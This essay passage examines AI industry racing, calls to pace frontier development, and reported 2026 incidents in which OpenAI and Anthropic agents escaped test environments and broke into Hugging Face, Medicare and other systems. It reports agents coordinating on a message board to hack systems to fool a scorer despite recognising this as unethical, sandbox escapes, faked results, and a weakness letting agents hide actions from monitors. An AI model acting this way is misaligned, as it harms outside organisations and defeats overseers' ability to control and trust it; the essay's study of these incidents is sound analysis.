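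Coxon objects that competition defeats the defence. According to The Next Web, he said that researchers can see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Staff at any company can believe this. If people at three companies each think theirs is the most careful, all three will race and at least two will be wrong.

Russell told AFP that chief executives want to stop but cannot do so alone because of pressure from their investors. He said some have admitted this publicly and others have told him privately (NDTV). Nobody else can check the private conversations. They also flatter the executives by presenting them as forced to continue by investors, when the executives chose to raise the money and stand to gain from it.

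Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, thinks money matters more than Amodei realises. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei may be sincere but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he observes that Amodei was very concerned, but not enough to delay the listing, which went ahead in November. Fear of a competitor and hope of profit both push a company to keep building, so observers cannot tell from that decision which one motivated it.

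### Asking for a way to slow down

If no company can slow down alone, companies might still do so together. Armstrong and colleagues note that teams that make agreements need not end up at the Nash equilibrium. In 2026, people inside the industry began publicly asking for such agreements.

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of humans losing control of AI. It also argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or pause frontier development. A blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), called this convenient for Anthropic, whose billions of dollars in revenue would continue while its competitors made no progress.

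The employees' letter followed in late July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. More than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. According to The Decoder, Amodei signed too. The signatories wrote that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together do not exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

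A comment by Shantanu Jain of OpenAI could summarize the race model. In The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI*, he says that companies and countries have an interest in pushing "the accelerator all the way down", even if humanity would do better if the technology arrived more slowly.

The letter's signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this explains why so many people signed. They could support creating a way to slow development without agreeing that it was time to use it or endorsing any particular view of the danger. The letter is strong evidence that many insiders fear losing control of the pace, but much weaker evidence that they want a slowdown now.

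Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that their employers mostly reacted warmly. OpenAI agreed with potentially pacing development and hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement", and Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had moved to the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

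On 12 September Amodei went further than the letter and called for a slowdown. He said AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He also said the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shown him what a misaligned group of agents might do. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this prediction. The agents' behaviour in July supports his worry about misalignment, but cannot by itself show how fast their abilities will grow.

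Amodei saw little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, and researchers would have learned little from studying them. He now thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. He uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make each advance safe while training and technical progress continue.

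His plan has three steps. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them to check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he asks for an antitrust waiver because competitors who agree to hold back may break the law. He also sets out four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

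Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and promised to admit evaluators as well. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Musk then said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). The race would then continue inside the companies, where recursive self-improvement takes place. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, also lists the heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft as supporters and Nvidia's Huang as a dissenter.

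The plan needs help from the US and Chinese governments, and both reacted badly. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. In China, the *Global Times* called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, as Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

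One answer to Trump's question is that companies often seek regulation because it suits them. Il Foglio calls the plan a sort of cartel of the largest American developers. A company that accepts a burdensome constraint gains an advantage once the state imposes it on competitors who find it harder to bear. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "Bootleggers and Baptists", because American preachers and illegal liquor sellers both favoured bans on legal sales. Il Foglio argues that the same party plays both roles here. This is a good reason not to let Anthropic write the rules. But the preachers may have been right that alcohol was harmful, even though bootleggers also wanted the bans, and the objection likewise doesn't settle whether the rules would make anyone safer.

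Agreeing on a speed for AI development is difficult in practice because it requires a way to measure that speed. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier. Amodei's precedent is the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union capped their missiles. The New Indian Express replies that a satellite can count missiles, whereas a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Any agreement therefore requires access from the inside, which a foreign government is much less likely to grant than a company.

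By November Amodei had turned from agreement between companies to legislation, proposing five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had already begun working with evaluators, and an accord between the White House and leading companies had recommended similar steps across the industry. Amodei still considered a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

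### The objection about China

Even if every American developer kept to an agreement, Chinese developers might not. Amodei shares this worry. Anthropic has argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leaders can shape its rules, and that democracies should not make it easier for China to catch up. Trump said more bluntly that "whoever wins AI, wins", which in the race model is an enmity close to 1.

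The objection assumes that China would keep developing AI at the same speed if the United States slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives reasons to doubt this. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, measured by release dates. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. Based on past experience, that should give them a lead of about 13 months. The think tank IFP estimates that Chinese developers make up half of that through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

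Chinese developers also pick up proven methods and buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. That benefit shrinks when the leader slows. If American companies held each model back for another six months, Chinese developers would also learn from it six months later, and the gap might hardly change.

Limiting the computing power that American companies use would shorten their lead, but by less than one might expect. If a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives them a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage would shorten the lead by a little over three months. This rule of thumb comes from a period when people did most AI research. It would be a poor guide if recursive self-improvement takes hold, because a country that leaves that process unrestricted could gain ground much faster. Chinese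 models are closest to American ones in writing software, the skill that matters most for recursive self-improvement.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* reaches a more confident conclusion about a smaller demand. It estimates that the safety rules campaigners want would cost perhaps 1 or 2 per cent, while America has a tenfold advantage in computing power. This is a good answer to people who oppose testing and reporting requirements because of competition with China. It has little bearing on a deliberate slowdown, which would slow America more. Most people who favour a complete pause want China to join it by treaty.

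Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks what "leading" would achieve. A slightly better model would not by itself bring military domination, which also depends on factories, energy, alliances and logistics. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he questions whether the United States would still control it. Winning the race would then be worth much less than the competitors suppose.

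Whether China would join an agreement may depend on how Chinese leaders see the danger. The New Indian Express describes a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model accounts for the gap between the players, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control and doubt about whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. The laggard stops sprinting when it comes to fear catastrophe more, and restricting its chip supply does not make it stop. The newspaper complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing information about incidents with Beijing.

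Amodei's language may also hinder cooperation with China. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate with people who call it a "grave danger", and suggests starting from what both sides stand to lose. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps in September towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents.

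## What developers' conduct has shown

If competition leads companies to skimp on precautions, their conduct should show it. Between April and July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser) from OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' computer systems while the companies were training or testing them. Both companies also disclosed failures and stopped some of their own work, which is harder to reconcile with critics' claim that the incidents prove recklessness.

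### The Hugging Face intrusion

On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI admitted that its own models had carried out the attack.

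OpenAI had been running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. The company uses such tests to decide what safeguards a model needs, and had turned off some of the usual protections to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets are impossible to break into in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and began exchanging messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

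Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a group that studies AI risk, investigated how the agents behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). The agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood the scoring, and the attack did not improve their results.

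The agents did limited damage. OpenAI's technical report lists 41 Hugging Face servers on which the agents ran code, along with stolen credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. One agent also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had got into four other services, which OpenAI did not name. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

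Early coverage was generous to the agents as well. In late July Fortune (2026) reported that the AI didn't know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' recorded reasoning, published a month later, contradicts the first claim. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the activity as unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90 per cent joined it anyway, though a few refused. This is misalignment in the plain sense, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do it. Greenblatt (2026) adds, however, that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

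OpenAI's staff had several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after an internal service failed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its tests on 7 July, and four days later the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

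Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July failure did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. But it concedes that it already had software for monitoring agents' reasoning and had not run it on these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The omission fits the race model, but it could equally have been an oversight.

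OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests. OpenAI expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

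### How independent the investigation was

The METR and Redwood researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read about 1,300 unredacted transcripts with the help of AI, interviewed nine staff members and took no payment. OpenAI had originally offered two days but invited them back twice when they needed more data. The researchers called the arrangement an excellent precedent.

The terms also left out much of what the public would want to know. OpenAI chose the dates, and nearly all the evidence came from the week of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) also noted. The agreement covered seven questions about the agents' behaviour but excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its response, and whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators said that nothing important to their conclusions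 was missing except where they noted it.

Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the material. Copies of the same model had taken part in the attack, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings about the agents are still the best available. The account of missed warnings, however, comes from OpenAI. It is credible because it embarrasses the company, but no outsider has checked whether it is complete.

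METR wants future investigators to have more access, including permission to run the models involved and study their training data. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

### Anthropic's three breaches

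OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review its own records, starting on 23 July. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found three breaches by the next day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, reports that six of the 141,006 test runs the company reviewed, the earliest from April, had reached the real systems of three organisations.

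In the most serious case, Claude took credentials from a company and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and it stole credentials from a security firm. In the third, it broke into a company's web application after scanning about 9,000 possible targets.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue because of a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular. It therefore considers the breaches closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. That is a fair description of the runs in which Claude had little reason to doubt what it had been told, but it fits the most serious case less well. In that case an older model, Opus 4.7, recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5,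 which published the package, suspected that it was on the real internet but then convinced itself otherwise. Only the newest model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic is cautiously encouraged by this but admits that three incidents are too few to show a trend.

Anthropic promised to monitor its tests more closely and check its suppliers more strictly, and it began arranging a review by METR. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident-database entry with an AI-generated summary, also mentions a temporary halt in training and a reorganisation.

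### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an agent running on an unreleased OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI discovered this in August while reviewing old training incidents because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay. The agent had also breached other government websites. OpenAI says the agent saw no personal health records.

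Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, after Sam Altman had declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* quotes Kwon as admitting that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The government may also have lost time, since Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

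Kwon's explanation is plausible, but the timing counts against OpenAI. In July, OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it connected its agents to the attack, but by then Hugging Face had already made the attack public and law enforcement had a report. In August, when nobody in Australia was asking questions, OpenAI took at least ten days to write.

| Incident | First known breach | Developer noticed | Developer told those affected | Public learned |
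|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's three breaches | April | 23–24 July | 27 July, though it had yet to reach one of the three | 30 July from Anthropic |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September | Late September from the prime minister |

In all three cases the developer took longer to notice the breach than to report it. A law requiring prompt reporting, which Kwon said OpenAI would support, would have shortened the delay in Australia by a few weeks at most, less than better monitoring would have.

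OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests and notifies those affected before it fully understands an incident. It told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. It is also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, and by late October it had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity. The well-known cases are therefore a small part of the total, though the count does not measure how serious the incidents were. Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same inquiry that his company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach in Australia.

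### Pauses and restraint

Anthropic could probably have kept its breaches quiet, because the two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. It told both organisations, published an unflattering account and urged its competitors to search their own records. This is better evidence of good faith than any statement of values, although Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's troubles became public.

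In April, before any of this was known, it had also limited the release of Mythos, then its most powerful model, to a small group of trusted organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped work it wanted to do. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and moved staff to security and safety. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer, while smaller ones continued. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

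The improvements were not enough to stop another research model from gaining limited access to the internet in September, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI announced this three weeks later in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

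Before resuming frontier AI training, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own defences. The agents found several ways out, which OpenAI says it has closed. The day before OpenAI announced the restart, METR and Redwood published a separate pilot review, conducted earlier in the year, which had found further weaknesses. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told METR and Redwood it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

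These pauses complicate the claim that no company can stop alone. OpenAI stopped twice within about two months, to its own disadvantage and without any agreement with competitors. But each pause lasted two weeks or less and followed a failure that the company could hardly ignore. Amodei thinks that safety research needs an extra year or two. A two-week pause is weak evidence that a company would stop for a year, especially if a competitor were about to overtake it. OpenAI also decided for itself when conditions were safe enough to resume.

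Halting evaluations is a more doubtful kind of restraint. Anthropic's halt protected outsiders from the tests, but the company knew less about how dangerous its models were until it resumed testing.

### Grades from outside

The Future of Life Institute, an American think tank, publishes an AI Safety Index twice a year. For the latest edition, released on 7 July 2026, seven AI and governance experts graded nine companies in six categories:

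- risk assessment
- current harms
- safety frameworks
- existential safety
- governance and accountability
- information sharing

In a safety assessment of nine AI companies, Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C and Meta a D+, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed, according to Min's South Korean press report, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (2026). No company earned an A in any category. The graders considered all nine companies' efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate" (NDTV, *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*). They also accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier safety commitments (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026).

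The experts worked from public information and a survey of the companies. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, so their grades may partly reflect how little they disclose. Mistral objected that the framework does not suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. The publisher, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on AI under the slogan "Fighting for a human future", and readers who reject its view of existential risk have reason to discount the failing grades in that category.

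Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that Anthropic led five of the six categories while facing questions about a reported link between its technology and a missile strike on a girls' school in Iran. The graders criticised its "questionable military engagements", but it still finished first. An overall grade averages very different kinds of conduct, so a reader who cares most about one kind may learn little from it.

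More fundamentally, grades based on published policies and companies' own answers can show which developers promise more and explain themselves better, but not whether their precautions work. When the index appeared, Anthropic's models had already broken into at least one company and OpenAI's had been inside the Medicare portal. The graders could not have known about these incidents because the developers had not noticed them.

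### Negligence, recklessness and bad faith

The incidents support two criticisms of OpenAI and Anthropic. Their containment was weak, since agents at both companies reached systems they should never have touched, and OpenAI's containment failed again after an overhaul. Both companies were also slow to warn the people affected, mostly because they were slow to notice the incidents.

Whether this amounts to recklessness depends on what people at the companies knew. Recklessness means seeing a danger and carrying on, whereas negligence means missing a danger that a careful company would have seen. Anthropic did not know that its test machines were online, which looks like negligence. OpenAI came closer to recklessness when it let a run continue on 27 June and resumed testing on 7 July, because staff had already seen agents misbehave. By OpenAI's account, though, nobody in charge had connected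 the warning signs.

The evidence of bad faith is weaker. A company determined to hide its failures would probably not have invited METR and Redwood in, or emailed the Australian government at all. But outsiders cannot rule out bad faith in OpenAI's case, because the independent investigators had no mandate to examine how the company handled its warnings.

The incidents also don't provide the yearly probability of extinction that Jones's calculation requires. One of the investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". The attack does show that current agents can cooperate in pursuing an aim nobody gave them, even when they recognise that they shouldn't, which makes it harder to dismiss misalignment as speculation. But these agents were trying to get a better test score, and people shut them down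 within days of noticing. Nobody can work out from that how a far more capable system would behave.

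## How people decide whether to trust a developer

Most people hear of an event like the Hugging Face attack in a headline, and few will read the investigators' account. Their conclusions about OpenAI depend on what they already think of the company, how frightening they find the technology and who is telling them. Psychologists studied these influences long before chatbots existed, mainly in workplaces and in communities near nuclear plants.

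### Ability, good will and integrity

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) draws on earlier research to identify three qualities that make someone seem trustworthy. Ability means skill in a particular field. Benevolence means wanting to do good for the person relying on them, apart from any profit. Integrity means keeping to principles that this person finds acceptable, and people judge it partly by whether deeds match words. Some people are also more inclined to trust others in general, which matters most when they know little about the party they are judging.

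Complaints about AI companies concern different qualities. The escapes from test environments cast doubt on the companies' ability to contain their models. The charge that they gamble with lives for profit concerns their benevolence. The Safety Index graders attacked the integrity of four companies by accusing them of weakening earlier commitments. Hubinger, replying to Coxon, defended Anthropic's good will but conceded that it does not yet have the ability to align a superintelligence. In Mayer and colleagues' model, a serious lack of any one of these qualities can undermine trust. Their example is a well-meaning mentor who does real harm to an employee's career because they don't know how the organisation works.

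Ability in one field is also weak evidence of ability in another. A developer whose coding tools work very well has shown that it can build capable models, but not that it can control them. Someone who fears superintelligence may even see that success as bad news.

The complaint that companies have no right to decide alone would apply even to a company with none of these failings. People give trust willingly, and those whom a developer endangers without asking have not given it. Mayer and colleagues separate trust from cooperation for a similar reason, since people often cooperate with someone they distrust when they have no alternative. ChatGPT's popularity is therefore poor evidence that its users trust OpenAI.

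This model describes a relationship between two people at work, such as an employee and a manager, so applying it to a company and the public is an extrapolation. It predicts that integrity matters most early in a relationship, when people have little direct evidence of good will and depend on what third parties tell them. Most of the public is permanently in that position with AI developers. This may partly explain why former employees receive so much attention, since they can compare what a company tells the public with what its staff tell one another.

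### Dread and unfamiliarity

People's view of a developer also depends on how dangerous its technology feels. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked several groups, including students and members of the League of Women Voters, to rate 30 hazards. People's judgements of risk closely followed how much dread a hazard inspired and how likely they thought an accident was to be fatal. In a 1987 review, Slovic grouped the characteristics that affect perceived risk into two categories, dread and unfamiliarity.

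People rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale on every undesirable characteristic, seeing its risks as involuntary, delayed, unknown, uncontrollable and catastrophic. They rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as more familiar, more voluntary and much less catastrophic.

People probably divide AI in the same way. Chatbots are familiar and people choose to use them, whereas the superintelligence that Coxon describes has almost every characteristic that made nuclear power frightening. Someone can therefore use Claude every day and still dread what Anthropic will build next.

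*The Laws of Fear*, a review essay on Slovic's work by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2001), concludes that people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead of such feelings. That is good advice about X-rays, which have a long record, but superintelligence has no record, and the experts are offering opinions too. Also, some items on Slovic's list cannot be mistakes. A person may estimate the size of a risk correctly and still object to it because it is involuntary.

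### Why trust falls faster than it rises

In April 1992 Slovic surveyed people about the management of a fictitious nuclear power plant. Respondents considered 45 hypothetical news events, each on its own, and stated whether it would raise or lower their trust in the plant's managers, and by how much (Slovic 1998, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*). Slovic reported in 1993 that bad events had a much greater effect than good ones, and called this the asymmetry principle: trust is easier to destroy than to create.

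One reason people lose trust in a developer quickly and regain it slowly is that an accident happens on a particular day and makes the news, while safety mostly consists of nothing happening. This pattern may also be sound statistical reasoning. If, for illustration, a careful developer has a 1 per cent chance of a serious breach in any month and a careless one has a 10 per cent chance, an observer who hears of a breach should multiply the odds that the developer is careless by ten. A month without a breach has a probability of 99 per cent at the careful company and 90 per cent at the careless one, so it should lower those odds by a factor of only 1.1. Undoing the effect of one breach therefore takes about 24 quiet months, because 1.1 multiplied by itself 24 times is roughly 10.

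Unlike Slovic's plant, real companies have a history. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) describes two surveys, on nuclear power and the food supply, in which people's initial trust in the industry mattered as well as whether the news was good or bad. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (2004), Poortinga and Pidgeon questioned 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad events again had the larger effect, but the researchers asked whether this was because the events were bad or because of attitudes people already held. If people interpret news to fit what they believe, those who distrust an industry will take a failure as confirmation and dismiss a success as publicity. Existing distrust would then explain some of the larger effect of bad news.

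Trust may also depend on how specific the news is. In *Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry*, White and Eiser (2005) predicted a smaller asymmetry for information about general policies than for concrete events. Developers' good news tends to be a policy, such as a new safety framework, while their bad news tends to be an event, such as a break-in. Comparing public reactions to the two may therefore overstate the effect of bad news, because part of that effect comes from the news being concrete. A fairer comparison would use a concrete success, such as Anthropic's newest model stopping its attack once it concluded that the target was real.

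Successes of that sort are hard for the public to recognise. In *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, White and Eiser (2006) ran two experiments on how trust changes after eight types of event. They classified the events using signal detection theory, which distinguishes decisions by whether someone raised the alarm and whether the danger was real. OpenAI's decision on 27 June to let its test continue was a miss, as everybody could see once Hugging Face had been hacked. When the company pauses training, outsiders usually can't tell whether it has averted an accident or reacted to a false alarm.

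### How Coxon's warning spread

Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's post spread much further than earlier warnings partly because of an availability cascade, an idea from *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999). People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. When many people talk about a danger, examples come to mind more easily, so the danger seems more likely and still more people talk about it.

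Two social processes drive such a cascade. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt what others seem to believe, because they assume those others know more. In a reputational cascade, people say what seems acceptable to win approval or avoid blame, whatever they privately think.

A standard model shows that a crowd can agree on the basis of little evidence. People decide one after another whether a warning is right, starting from even odds. Each has a private hunch that is correct 60 per cent of the time, and sees what earlier people decided but not their hunches. The first person follows her hunch. The second follows his if it agrees with her decision, and otherwise tosses a coin. If the first two decide the same way, the third does best to copy them even against her own hunch, and so does everyone after her. If they disagree, their decisions cancel out and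 the next person is in the same position as the first.

The first two people are both right 48 per cent of the time, both wrong 28 per cent and split 24 per cent. The crowd therefore settles on the right answer about 63 per cent of the time (48/(48 + 28)). A million people who agree are hardly more reliable than one person with a hunch, because almost all of them copied others and added no information, even though copying was the best choice for each of them.

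More than 100 million views are thus almost no evidence of whether Coxon is right, even if every viewer had agreed with him. The support of Hubinger, Marks and Benton counts for more, because they know the work first-hand, and Kuran and Sunstein expect people with good private information to resist a cascade. But the three work at the same company. Beliefs can also cascade within a small group, and Coxon said he was repeating what researchers tell one another. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view separately.

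Social pressure may also have worked the other way. If senior people do tone down their fears for the press, as Coxon claims, his post made it easier for them to admit what they already believed. Kuran and Sunstein recognise that campaigns can do this, and that they often benefit society by starting a debate about a rarely discussed problem. They call people who try to start a cascade "availability entrepreneurs", whether their motives are selfless or selfish. Coxon, with his newspaper exclusive and his helpers, fits the description.

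Kuran and Sunstein's main example of a harmful cascade is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, next to an old waterway where a chemical company had buried more than 21,000 tons of waste. In 1978 a resident named Lois Gibbs read alarming stories in the local newspaper and began organising her neighbours. Officials had done little to reassure people, probably because they feared arousing distrust, and the health department produced figures without explaining them. Scientists who doubted the danger had little influence, and critics treated doubters as accessories to a cover-up. The state and federal governments relocated hundreds of families. In 1980 Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, at an initial cost of $1.6 billion over five years. According to Kuran and Sunstein, later studies found no abnormal health trends among the residents, and an analysis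 of 6,000 samples found no evidence of contamination in the evacuated area.

Investigators could test the soil, air and water at Love Canal, but nobody can test a superintelligence that does not exist yet, so it is too early to say whether Coxon's warning is a false alarm or a true one. People still use the concept of availability cascades to dismiss public fear. The technology investor Marc Andreessen considers it the most important idea he has encountered in 20 years. His *Availability Cascades* introduces it with H. L. Mencken's remark that politicians alarm the public with "an endless series of hobgoblins, most of them imaginary". But availability cascades can also spread unfounded confidence, and Kuran and Sunstein include businesses among those who exploit them.

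Lichtenberg also offers a less psychological explanation. When Hinton and Leike gave their warnings, data centres were hardly a political issue. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having one nearby, and governors of both parties had begun to restrict them, so Coxon was addressing people who were already angry with the industry. The two explanations are compatible, because a receptive audience makes a cascade easier to start. The Hugging Face attack and the employees' letter had also come only weeks before, and their effects cannot be separated on the basis of a single episode.

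### What people make of a company's own warning

When a company warns that its own product could be deadly, people have to work out why it would say so. Some take the warning as candour. According to research that Mayer and colleagues cite, people trust a speaker less if he has something to gain by lying, and a company seems to gain little by admitting that it may lose control of its next product.

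A company that warns early about a risk protects itself against a later charge of concealment, so an early warning is only moderate evidence of good character. Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, observes that many risks never attract attention, so quiet and diligent work is often enough. But if a risk does become a public issue, the earlier silence may look suspicious. OpenAI faced this suspicion in Australia over the Medicare breach.

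A frank warning may damage trust. A company that warns AI could cause human extinction but keeps building it appears to contradict itself, which makes it seem to have less integrity. Amodei's argument that it is better for a careful developer to lead could resolve the contradiction, but mainly for people who already believe Anthropic is careful.

Critics suspect that the warnings about AI are advertising, and Axios reports that they accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of hyping their products to raise the companies' valuations. A warning that a machine might end the world implies that it is very powerful, and Anthropic's shares began trading about two months after Coxon's post. But if the warnings were advertising, insiders would probably sound more frightened in public than in private. Coxon, who insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt", says they sound more frightened in private. Axios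 had talked to dozens of people inside the companies over several months and found them increasingly alarmed, but this is weaker support than it first appears, because people talking to reporters know they have an audience.

The content of the warnings is better evidence of the researchers' motives. An advertiser might boast that a product is dangerously clever but would hardly add, as Hubinger did, that the company has no plan for controlling it. The researchers may therefore be sincere, even if their warnings also help sales as the advertising theory claims.

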